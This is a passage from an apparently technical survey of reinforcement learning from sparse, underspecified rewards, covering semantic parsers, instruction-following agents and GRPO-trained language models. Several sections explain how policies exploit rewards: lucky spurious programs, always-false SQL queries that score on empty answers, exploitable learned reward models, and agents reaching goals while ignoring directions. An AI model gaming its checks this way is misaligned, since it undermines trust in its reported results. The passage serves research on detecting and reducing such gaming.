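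MeRL recovered 4.7 of the 22.8 points, or about a fifth. On the validation mazes, it recovered 10.0 of 22.7 points, or 44%, but more than half of that improvement did not carry over to new mazes. MeRL tuned its reward weights on the validation set, which had only 60 mazes, so the weights probably adapted to peculiarities of those mazes.

BoRL closed about a tenth of the gap on both sets. Its 2.5-point gain on the test set is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is less certain than MeRL's gain.

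### Gains on real questions

Agarwal and colleagues reran MAPO on questions about tables and added their changes one at a time. These are average test accuracies, in percent, of single models over five runs.

| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| MAPOX | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| MAPOX with BoRL | 43.8 | 74.2 |
| MAPOX with MeRL | 44.1 | 74.8 |

The full method gained 1.2 points on WikiTableQuestions, with 0.4 from better exploration and 0.8 from the learned reward (MeRL). On WikiSQL, it gained 2.4 points, with 1.8 from exploration and 0.6 from MeRL.

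Ensembles scored higher than single models. On WikiTableQuestions, ten MeRL models reached 46.9%, compared with 46.3% for ten MAPO models. On WikiSQL, five MeRL models reached 76.9%, compared with 74.2% for five MAPO models. A ten-model MAPO ensemble had scored 74.9% on WikiSQL the year before, so MeRL's 2.7-point lead depends partly on the size of the MAPO ensemble used for comparison.

These gains are small compared with the gain from human labels. Mudrakarta and colleagues' parser improved by about seven points when they retrained it using answers that crowd workers gave for altered tables. The comparison is rough because the parser and objective were different, but it suggests that the learned reward left many spurious programs in place.

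As a simpler alternative to MeRL, Agarwal and colleagues trained a normal MAPOX parser, then used the validation questions to learn a scoring rule that chose among the parser's candidate programs at test time. With the same features as the auxiliary reward, this rule lowered test accuracy on WikiTableQuestions by 3.0 points. When the rule also used the parser's probabilities, accuracy rose by 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for MeRL.

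The scoring rule's task is harder than the auxiliary reward's. During training, the checker removes every program with a wrong answer, so the auxiliary reward only has to rank the rest. The scoring rule is used at test time, when there is no checker, and features such as program length are weak evidence of whether an answer is right.

### When validation exposes an accident

MeRL depends on the assumption that accidental success does not generalise. But the validation set uses the same underspecified reward as the training set, so a program that gets the right answer by luck counts as successful there too. Validation can therefore reveal a flawed strategy only when that strategy gives wrong answers on the validation questions.

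If a model misreads a share s of questions but still gets the right answer on a share q of those, its validation accuracy is s(1 − q) lower than it would be with a correct reading. For example, if 1% of questions ask about silver medals and the Gold column gives the right answer to 60% of them, a model that reads the Gold column loses 0.4 percentage points. In a validation set of 3,000 questions, that is 12 errors, which may be enough to notice.

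A parser that treats "at least" as "more than" loses much less accuracy. The two interpretations differ only if a table contains exactly the number in the question. If 1% of questions say "at least" and 1% of those involve an exact match, the mistake lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or 0.3 errors in 3,000 questions. Most validation sets of that size would contain no question that reveals it.

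A parser can learn a faulty shortcut without losing accuracy if the tables share a convention. For the WikiTableQuestions question "Who was the first oldest living president?", the MAPO parser took the first row of the table, which was correct only because the table was in date order. The MeRL parser looked for the earliest date instead. Many tables list events by date, so the MAPO parser's shortcut will often give correct answers on the validation set too.

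The features may explain this. Unlike the program that takes the first row, the program that looks for the earliest date uses a column whose name matches the question. A preference for matching columns can develop on questions where ignoring them gives wrong answers, and then apply to sorted tables, where validation alone could not have favoured either program. The preference carries over more easily because eleven weights are too few to encode a separate rule for each type of question.

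But the auxiliary reward can distinguish between programs only if their features differ. On the question about languages with at least 20,000 speakers, the MeRL parser chose the right comparison and the MAPO parser did not. The two programs use the same number and column and are equally long, so all eleven features have the same values for both. The auxiliary reward was therefore the same for both programs, and the MeRL parser must have learned the difference from other questions or picked the right one by chance.

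Faults in the checker are worse, because exploiting them works everywhere. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes one in training data for database queries. If the correct answer to a question is empty, a query whose condition is always false earns the full reward.

WikiSQL contains many questions of this kind. In *LLMSQL*, Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025) ran its annotated queries as ordinary database queries, and 49.25% returned nothing. Most failed only because the query and the table differed in capitalization, but about 8% still returned nothing after the researchers corrected this. A parser that returns an empty result whenever it is unsure would score better on such questions than one that guesses, in both training and validation. If a feature identified queries that return nothing, MeRL could learn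 to reward them more.

Validation can therefore help remove accidental successes that vary from one context to the next, but it favours any exploit that works reliably, such as the circling in the boat race.

Test accuracy also counts answers that are correct by luck, so the higher accuracy is consistent with fewer lucky answers but doesn't show that there were fewer. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the improvement with three pairs of programs, but they do not report how many of each parser's correct answers came from spurious programs.

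### Where the two benchmarks stand in 2026

Language models have since scored much higher than these parsers. On WikiSQL, *SQuaD-SQL* (2026) reports 86.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on examples written by GPT-4o. Pihulski and colleagues say that researchers now use WikiSQL less because of its errors, and they published a corrected version. On that version, DeepSeek-R1 answered 88.4% of 1,000 sampled questions correctly without seeing any examples, and several small models passed 90% after training on the annotated queries. MeRL reached its 74.8% by training on answers alone, so these figures do not show how much learning from sparse rewards has improved.

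WikiTableQuestions allows a closer comparison. In *Table-R1*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on several table datasets, including WikiTableQuestions. For that dataset, the model received a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, plus some credit for correct formatting. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 81.2%. The model reasons in text and then states an answer, so it does not have to write a program. A version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.8%, and QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, scored 85.4% without any special training on tables. Yang and colleagues had another language model recheck answers that did not match exactly, so their scoring is somewhat more lenient than that used for the older results.

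Systems that write programs score almost as high. *MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.4% for a system in which several language-model agents vote on facts and formulas before one of them writes a Python program. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (Pyo, Seok and Lee, 2026) reports 84.3% after training a small model to choose between a program's result and an answer reasoned out in text. Correcting clear errors in the test answers raised this to 85.3%.

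*TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) examined 600 wrong answers from current systems, on tables ranging from short to too long for a model to read at once. The most common mistake was still connecting the question to the wrong column or value, which happened in 42.3% of cases.

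## Instruction-following agents in simulated environments, 2017 to 2021

An agent that acts in a simulated world has a harder task than a parser that queries a table. It works from images, its mistakes change what it sees next, and it succeeds only by bringing the world into the right state. Researchers made this task learnable by adding rewards for partial progress. Some of these rewards depend only on the goal, while others depend on the wording of the instruction. Only the latter can distinguish an agent that succeeded by following the instruction from one that succeeded by accident.

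### Moving blocks by immediate reward

Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to rearrange up to 20 blocks on a board. The agent sees the board from above and reads an instruction such as "Toyota, right side of SRI", which identifies blocks by their logos. At each step it either moves one block a short distance in one of four directions or stops. That gives 81 possible actions. An average task takes about 15 steps, so there are about 4 × 10²⁸ action sequences of that length.

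The reward is 1 for stopping with the blocks in the right place, −1 for stopping with them anywhere else or trying an impossible move, and −0.02 for any other step. This reward is extremely sparse but only mildly underspecified. Of 100 instructions that Misra, Langford and Artzi sampled, 92 described where the block should end up and not how to get there, so any route was acceptable.

REINFORCE multiplies the update for each action by rewards from the whole rollout. Misra, Langford and Artzi used only the reward r that arrives immediately after the action:

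θ ← θ + α Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

This approach treats each step as a separate decision, a setting known as a contextual bandit, which in theory needs far fewer samples. It also makes credit assignment trivial if the immediate reward indicates whether the step was good. The original reward does not, because it is −0.02 for nearly every step.

They therefore added two shaping terms. The first rewards progress towards the goal:

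F₁ = φ₁(s′) − φ₁(s), where φ₁(s) = −(distance from s to the goal, in block widths).

A move that brings the Toyota block half a width closer earns 0.5. The second term, F₂, uses a demonstration. The score φ₂(s, a) is 1 if the demonstration contains the same action in a state within one block width of the current one, and −0.02 otherwise. F₂ is the change in this score since the previous step.

The table shows how far, in block widths, the blocks ended up from their targets on development instructions. Each figure is the best of three runs.

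| Training | Mean error |
|---|---|
| None (stop immediately) | 5.95 |
| Imitating demonstrations | 4.65 |
| REINFORCE with both shaping terms | 5.57 |
| Immediate reward with both shaping terms | 3.60 |
| The same, without F₁ (distance) | 4.33 |
| The same, without F₂ (demonstration) | 3.74 |
| Immediate reward equal to minus the distance | 8.36 |

The distance term reduced the error by 0.73 and the demonstration term by only 0.14. But the agent had also started from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. Without that starting policy or the demonstration term, the error was 5.45, barely better than doing nothing, so rewarding progress was not enough to train an agent from scratch. Demonstrations for one in eight training examples provided most of the benefit.

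The last row shows why the reward has to be the change in distance. If the reward is instead minus the distance, a step toward the goal still earns a large penalty whenever the goal is far away. Learning failed to converge with this reward.

Learning from immediate rewards has its own exploration problem. Suhr and Artzi (2018), in *Situated Mapping of Sequential Instructions to Actions with Single-step Reward Observation*, found it in ALCHEMY, the beaker domain of SCONE. Most tasks there begin by removing liquid, so adding liquid receives negative rewards early in training. The agent soon stops adding liquid and never learns that doing so is rewarded later on. Their method computes the immediate reward of every possible action in each state the agent visits, including actions it would never have sampled.

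On sequences of five instructions, this raised test accuracy from 25.7% to 62.7% in ALCHEMY and from 4.4% to 62.0% in SCENE, compared with the method of Misra, Langford and Artzi. In TANGRAMS, where no type of action dominates early on, accuracy rose only from 57.9% to 62.4%. The SCENE result is fragile, since three of five training runs failed to learn and the reported figure comes from the run that did best on validation data.

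### Why the added rewards cancel

F₁ is an example of potential-based shaping. A potential φ assigns a number to every state, and the shaping term for a step from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. According to a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, adding such a term does not change how policies rank by total reward. The core of the proof takes two lines. Along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted shaping terms add up to

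[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿφ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹φ(sₙ₋₁)]
= γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is 0 after the episode ends, only −φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every trajectory from the same start state.

In the open maze with the instruction "Right Up Up Right", let φ be minus the number of squares to the goal, with γ = 1. Each move of the instructed route earns 1, for a total of 4. The route Up, Right, Right, Up also earns 1 per move, for the same total. The detour Left, Right, Right, Up, Up, Right earns −1 on the first move and 1 on each of the other five, so it also totals 4.

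With shaping, the agent gets an immediate signal that Left was a step in the wrong direction, which REINFORCE could learn only by averaging over many rollouts. But all three successful trajectories stay tied, including the one that contradicts every word of the instruction. This follows from the theorem, because separating two trajectories with equal reward would change the ranking that shaping is supposed to preserve. Potential-based shaping can therefore make a sparse reward easier to learn from, but when the reward is underspecified, it can't separate trajectories that follow the instruction from those that succeed without following it.

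The theorem covers only total reward, as Misra, Langford and Artzi acknowledge. An agent that learns from immediate rewards never adds up the shaping terms, so they don't cancel. In the maze, Right and Up still tie as first moves, because both bring the agent one square closer to the goal. Other first moves no longer tie, and the higher reward can go to a move that contradicts the instruction. "Left Up Up Right Right Right" leads to the same goal and has the same shaping total of 4, but its first move earns −1 while an opening Right earns 1, so training on immediate rewards would push the agent away from Left, the move it was told to make.

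The demonstration term, F₂, favours one route over others in this setting. It could address underspecification if the demonstrations followed the routes that the instructions describe. But Misra, Langford and Artzi generated the demonstrations by computing shortest paths from the start to the goal, without using the wording of the instructions. For the few instructions that specified a route, F₂ could therefore reward the wrong one.

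### Scoring actions against the words

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the intermediate reward from the instruction. They defined 15 tasks in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, each with a reward of 1 for reaching a certain place and 0 otherwise. One of their example instructions is "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

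The researchers cut recordings of human players into 2,708 three-second clips and collected 6,870 descriptions of them from crowd workers. They then trained a neural network to judge whether a description matches a stretch of play. Its only input about the play is the share of time steps on which the player used each of the game's 18 actions, with no images of the screen.

During training, the network compares the instruction with the agent's actions so far. The potential is the probability that they match minus the probability that they don't. At each step, the agent receives the change in potential as a reward. If an action raises the probability of a match from 0.5 to 0.8, the potential rises from 0 to 0.6 and the agent receives a reward of about 0.6.

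After 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward had completed a task 1,529 times on average, 69% more than the 903 times without it, although the abstract gives 60%. Learning was significantly faster on 11 of the 15 tasks and slower on one. That task had descriptions such as "Jump once then down", and the network had learned the word "jump" poorly because players usually jump while moving left or right.

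This reward depends on the words, but it would not help in the maze. Following "Right Up Up Right" and moving Up, Right, Right, Up both produce half Rights and half Ups, so the network would receive the same input for both. A better network would not solve the problem, because Goyal and colleagues deliberately used a potential-based reward and proved that any policy that was optimal without it remains optimal. The language affects what the agent tries first, but the original reward still determines what counts as success.

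A reward that resolves underspecification has to change which policies are optimal, as the auxiliary reward in MeRL does. Errors in such a reward can make the wrong behaviour optimal, a risk that safe shaping avoids.

### Learning to recognise success

The risk is greatest when a learned model supplies the entire reward, as in AGILE, the system introduced in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018). AGILE learns its reward because writing a program that checks every possible instruction can be as hard as understanding the language. Its agent moves blocks around a small grid. In the first task, the agent follows 990 instructions in a formal language, such as one for putting a red circle directly above a blue square.

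The reward model D(c, s) estimates the probability that state s satisfies instruction c. It learns from a fixed set of instructions paired with correct final states g, and from the states that the agent visits, which it treats as failures. Training minimises the average of

−log D(c, g) for the correct examples, and −log(1 − D(c, s)) for the visited states.

The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever D(c, s) is above 0.5.

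Even an accurate model of this kind is easy to exploit. Suppose 1% of the states an agent visits satisfy the instruction, and the model accepts all of those and 1% of the rest. About half of the rewards then go to states that don't satisfy it, and the agent will drift towards whichever rewarded states are easier to reach. AGILE partly defends against this, because a wrongly accepted state becomes a negative example once the agent starts visiting it.

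The same defence penalises real successes. As the agent improves, more of the states it visits are correct, and the model learns to reject them. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the visited states by the model's score and discarded the highest-scoring ones before training on the rest, with the best results at 75% discarded. When they discarded fewer, learning began faster but performance deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. However, the filter can't distinguish a success from a wrong state that the model accepts with high confidence, so it discards both, and the model isn't trained to reject the wrong state.

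The weakness did little harm in this small world. The agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the true reward, and did equally well on instructions held out of training. The reward model had a false-positive rate of 20–50% during the first 20 million steps, and Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these mistakes helped by giving the agent easier targets at first. The method needed many examples. With 8,000 correct final states, the agent succeeded only 60% of the time, and the best results required more than 100,000.

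In a second task, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a circle or an L. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote no reward function for this task. People judged 200 final states and accepted 58%. The agent succeeded on 92% of the boards with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in its way.

### Arriving without following the route

AGILE's reward model takes only states as input, so it can evaluate instructions about a final arrangement but not instructions about a route. In vision-and-language navigation, an agent follows directions through photographs or 3D scans of real buildings, and a reward for the final state doesn't measure whether the agent took the route described.

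The standard benchmark is Room-to-Room. *Neighbor-view Enhanced Model for Vision and Language Navigation* (2021) gives its size as 7,189 paths in 90 environments, with three written instructions for each path. The agent moves from one viewpoint to the next and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the target.

Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (*Stay on the Path*, 2019) pointed out that every path in the Room-to-Room dataset is the shortest route to its goal, so an agent that heads straight for the goal appears to follow the directions. They joined pairs of paths end to end to make a harder dataset, Room-for-Room, in which the described route is about 20 metres long and the direct one about 10.

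One agent received a common goal-based reward for each reduction in its distance to the target, plus 1 for success. Apart from discounting, this is potential-based shaping, so the agent got no extra reward for following the described route. A second agent received no reward until the end of the episode, when it got 1 for success plus a score for how closely it had followed the route.

That score is Coverage weighted by Length Score, or CLS. For a reference path R and an agent's path P, it is the product of two parts:

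- Path coverage, PC, is the average of exp(−d / d_th) over the points of R, where d is the distance from that point to the nearest point of P and d_th is the success threshold.
- The length score is E / (E + |E − length of P|), where E = PC × length of R is the length to expect from a path with that coverage.

Suppose the threshold distance is one square in the maze. The instructed route "Right Up Up Right" passes through five points. The path Up, Right, Right, Up passes through three of them and misses the other two by one square each. Its coverage is (3 + 2e⁻¹) / 5 ≈ 0.747, so the expected length is 0.747 × 4 ≈ 2.99. The actual length is 4, which gives a length score of 2.99 / 4 ≈ 0.75 and a CLS of 0.56. The instructed route has a CLS of 1. A reward that includes CLS therefore distinguishes two trajectories that receive the same goal reward.

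To find out how much the agents relied on the directions, Jain and colleagues tested them with all, part or none of the text. The table shows CLS, in percent, on Room-for-Room paths in buildings that were not in the training data.

| Text given to the agent | Goal reward | Goal and CLS reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 20.4 | 34.6 |
| Last five tokens | 20.4 | 25.3 |
| None | 17.4 | 23.0 |

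The agent trained only to reach the goal followed the route equally well with the full instruction and with just its last five tokens (roughly, words). A random walk scored 22.3 for covering the described route, higher than this agent scored with the full instruction. Yet this agent reached the goal slightly more often than the one trained on CLS (28.6% against 26.1%), so a comparison of success rates alone would have favored the agent that largely ignored the directions.

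Some of the improvement in CLS does not depend on the instructions. Without any text, the agent trained on CLS still scored 5.6 points higher than the other, perhaps because it took shorter paths. Comparing each agent's scores with and without instructions shows the effect of the text more clearly. Removing the instructions lowered one agent's score by 11.6 points and the other's by only 3.0.

### Paying for the route in the right order

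CLS does not measure the order in which the agent visits places. If the instruction describes the loop "Right Up Left Down", an agent that goes around it in the opposite direction visits the same points over the same distance and gets a perfect score of 1. Jain and colleagues assume that routes don't loop, but some Room-for-Room paths return to their start.

Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed a measure that takes order into account. Dynamic time warping pairs the points of two paths in order, from first to last, allowing one point to pair with several, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance, DTW. The normalised score is

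nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| × d_th)),

where |R| is the number of points in the reference path. For the loop in the wrong direction, the smallest total distance is 4 squares over five points, so nDTW is e^(−4/5) = 0.45. Up, Right, Right, Up also scores 0.45 against the instructed route. In a test with nine people who ranked simulated paths, nDTW agreed with their rankings better than CLS did for 162 reference paths and worse for 46.

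The agent's reward after each move is the change in nDTW. When these rewards are summed, the intermediate scores cancel, as they do with shaping terms, but the final score remains because nothing resets it to 0 at the end. In the maze, where the starting score is 0.14, the instructed route earns 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 and the contradictory one earns 0.31. The reward is dense and also breaks the tie between the two routes.

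The measured benefit was much smaller than in the earlier experiment. On Room-for-Room, the new reward raised nDTW from 26.9% to 30.4% and CLS from 33.4% to 35.4%, with almost no change in success. Ilharco and colleagues used their own implementation, and their agent with a goal reward already scored 33.4% on CLS, while Jain and colleagues' comparable agent had scored 20.4%. How badly an agent follows directions under a goal-only reward therefore depends on the details of training.

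Path rewards need a reference path for every instruction, as did Vogel and Jurafsky's map-following agent. Room-to-Room has these paths because its annotators described routes that already existed. A reference path can also be more specific than the instruction. If the text says only "go to the kitchen", CLS and nDTW still penalise every route except the reference. Imitation learning can also train an agent on actions that conflict with the instruction. *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2021) notes that earlier methods corrected a straying agent by sending it along the shortest path to the goal, which often did not match the directions.

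Success rates remain a poor guide in 2026 to whether a model follows its instructions. *NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) placed four navigation models at 3,252 forks and changed only the words that said which branch to take. Uni-NaVid, which has the highest published success rate of the four at 56.1%, produced the same next actions for both branches in 85.8% of cases. StreamVLN, with a success rate of 54.4%, did so in 32.4%. The test covers only the four actions after each fork, so it would miss a later correction.

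Robots that handle objects show a similar gap. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (October 2026) found that spoken-style corrections about how to perform a task led to success less often than simply trying again, and did not clearly work better than corrections with the opposite meaning.

### Turning failures into successes

Another response to sparse rewards is to change the instruction instead of the reward. If an agent told "Right Up Up Right" goes Right, Up, Up, Left, the training algorithm can store the trajectory as a success for the instruction "Right Up Up Left". OpenAI researchers introduced this idea in 2017 as hindsight experience replay, for simulated robot arms whose goals were positions. If the arm pushes an object to the wrong place, the algorithm treats that place as the goal.

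Relabelling a position goal only requires recording where the object ended up, but relabelling an instruction requires something to supply a sentence, and the result is only as good as that sentence. A relabeller that looked only at the agent's final square could just as well choose "Left Up Up Right", which ends in the same place, and the agent would receive a full reward for doing the opposite of two of the four words. Relabelling also normally leaves successful episodes unchanged, so the path Up, Right, Right, Up would keep both its reward and the instruction it contradicts.

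Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied relabelling to language models in *Replay Failures as Successes*, using Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR). Their instructions combine a task with several constraints, such as a word limit, a format and a tone. A response gets a reward of 1 only if it meets every constraint. If a model meets each of five constraints 40% of the time, independently, only about one response in 100 gets this reward.

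Averaging the constraints would give a denser reward, but two responses that meet different sets of three constraints out of five would both score 0.6. HiR keeps the reward of 1 or 0 and rewrites the instruction:

1. The model writes six responses to an instruction, and a checker records which constraints each one meets.
2. HiR selects two failed responses. Early in training it favours those in which the model was least certain of its next words, and later those that meet the most constraints.
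3. It deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction and stores the response with a reward of 1 under the shorter version.
4. It trains on these pairs together with the original ones, in which the same responses still have a reward of 0.

Relabelling an instruction by deleting constraints gives the model an example of a response that succeeds under one instruction and fails under another that differs only in those constraints. Zhang and colleagues show that training on such examples amounts to learning a preference between instructions as well as between responses. Because this method doesn't require writing a new sentence, the relabelled instruction is accurate whenever the checker is.

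They trained models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters on 16,000 instructions. They report that HiR outperformed existing methods with less computation and brought small models level with leading ones on instruction-following benchmarks. Some of that improvement could come from errors in the checker. Code verifies constraints such as length, but the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 judges constraints such as style, in both training and evaluation. If a model learned to satisfy that judge without satisfying the constraint, its test score would rise too.

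HiR also gives a model no examples of meeting a constraint that none of its responses has met. It removes that constraint from every replayed instruction, and responses to the original instruction still receive no reward.

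## Language models trained on pass-or-fail outcomes, 2024 to 2026

Most of the agents described so far had to learn what words meant from the reward. A language model has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it starts with a good idea of what an instruction asks for. Its responses are mostly sensible and some are correct, which makes an outcome reward much less sparse. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that learning from scratch would be nearly impossible because there are so many possible responses. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write any particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

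Pretraining also affects accidental success. Guu and colleagues showed that common objectives favour whichever successful trajectory is already most probable. A parser trained from scratch was at first not much more likely to choose the Silver column than the Gold column in the Olympic table. A language model will probably choose Silver first, so the same bias tends to strengthen the correct reading. It also strengthens any shortcut the model is already likely to take.

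In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a response, and a program called the verifier returns 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. In the best-known case, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large base model on mathematics, coding and logic problems without showing it any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

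The reward covered only the answer and the layout of the response, and other kinds of instruction-following got worse. The trained model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether responses obey checkable instructions such as a length limit, down from 58.6% for the base model. Later training stages added conversational examples and rewards for helpfulness, which raised the score to 83.3% in the released model.

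### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for language models at the time, trains a second network, often as large as the policy itself, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from other attempts at the same question:

1. The policy writes a group of G rollouts, a₁ to a_G, for one question. DeepSeek used 64 per question in its 2024 work and 16 for DeepSeek-R1.
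2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward Rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes each rollout's advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation).
4. Every token in rollout i receives the same advantage, Aᵢ.
5. The algorithm adjusts θ to increase the objective below, and then the new policy writes fresh rollouts.

J(θ) = (1 / G) Σᵢ (1 / |aᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β Dᵢₜ }

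|aᵢ| is the number of tokens in the rollout, and ρᵢₜ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. At the first update every ρᵢₜ is 1, and the gradient of ρᵢₜAᵢ is Aᵢ∇log π, as in REINFORCE. The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy, because once a token with a positive advantage has become 1 + ε times as probable, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective. The last term, Dᵢₜ, penalises drift from a reference model.

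If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. The seven negative advantages add up to −2.65, so the group's advantages sum to zero.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
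| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model rarely solves. For large groups, it multiplies the gradient of a question's success probability P by 1 / √(P(1 − P)). The two older objectives, expected reward and marginal likelihood, use factors of 1 and 1 / P. If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, the factor is about 32 for GRPO, 1 for expected reward and 1,000 for marginal likelihood.

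GRPO spreads credit within a rollout as uniformly as REINFORCE does, and later methods divide it more finely.

The clip also limits probability increases more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Raising the upper value of ε to 0.28 increased the system's AIME score from 36 to 38.

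### Choosing questions of the right difficulty

A group gives no signal if its rollouts all fail or all succeed, because every reward then equals the mean. If the model solves a question with probability p, the probability of this in a group of eight is (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸. That probability is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 92% when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

During training, the DAPO system uses dynamic sampling: it keeps sampling new questions and discards every group of answers that all received the same reward, until the batch is full. This raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, more than any other change to the system. According to Yue and colleagues, it also requires three to six times as many samples per batch.

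Filtering questions by difficulty discards the ones the model most needs to learn from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes such filtering for concentrating training on questions of medium difficulty, and instead gives hard questions more rollouts. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is only 8% in eight rollouts but 95% in 300.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a different objection. On the same question, only about 7% of failed rollouts are in a group of eight that includes a success. Dynamic sampling drops the other failures, which had an advantage of 0, so the average penalty for the remaining failures is about 15 times higher, while the average credit for a success barely changes. The paper concludes that the model mainly learns to avoid its observed mistakes. However, total credit and total penalty still cancel within each remaining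 group, so the imbalance is only in the averages per response.

More sampling cannot help if the model never solves a problem within any practical number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that in these cases the model needs some outside structure, such as a sequence of easier problems, before it can learn from the reward.

### From single answers to many turns

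DeepSeek-R1 answered in a single response and could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took a long time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes how researchers then extended outcome rewards to agents that browse the web, call tools and repair software. DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on a hard competition problem, while agents in one software-engineering set-up averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

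GRPO needs few changes to train agents over multiple turns. A rollout alternates between the model's responses and what the environment returns, such as a web page or an error message. The loss excludes the environment's text because the policy did not generate it, and the verifier scores the outcome after the last turn. But every turn in a rollout receives the same advantage. If an agent makes a wrong tool call on turn 3 and fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

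The reward is also underspecified in a new way, because an agent receives 1 whether it solves a task on the first attempt or after nine failed attempts.

### What agents learn from a terminal reward

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, examined what such training changes. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly by GRPO with 16 rollouts per task. The tasks included calling tools, querying databases and working in a computer terminal. Two others allowed them to score individual steps reliably:

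- In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it, for up to ten turns. The score for a step is the share of tests that the submitted program passes.
- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid with hazards in up to 70 moves. The score is the exact value of the move if the agent plays perfectly afterwards.

Training clearly raised success on whole tasks. To test whether it also improved individual decisions, Zhu and colleagues took equal numbers of intermediate states from the base model's and the trained model's trajectories. Both 4-billion-parameter models proposed 16 next actions from each state, and they compared the average scores. Comparing the models on the same states prevents either from looking better merely because it reached an easier one.

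They then repeated the comparison just after introducing an error. In FrozenLake, they inserted a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States after an error where the trained model chose better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
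| Base model's success rate when continuing after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success rate when continuing after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In ordinary states, the trained model's decisions were on average no better than the base model's, and possibly slightly worse. They were better after errors and late in trajectories. In a separate test on 191 failed tool calls, the trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

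The same pattern developed during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331, while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097. This is probably because the reward does not penalize a poor first draft if the agent repairs it before the turns run out, and GRPO gives that draft the same positive advantage as the final program. However, the step scores came from a fixed set of states that the base model had reached, so they may not reflect how the trained model performs in the states it usually visits.

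### How likely the trajectories were before training

Zhu and colleagues also measured how improbable the trained model's actions were under the base model, using tasks in a computer terminal. They computed each action's negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable actions. The mean was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so most of the trained model's individual actions were ones the base model might have taken.

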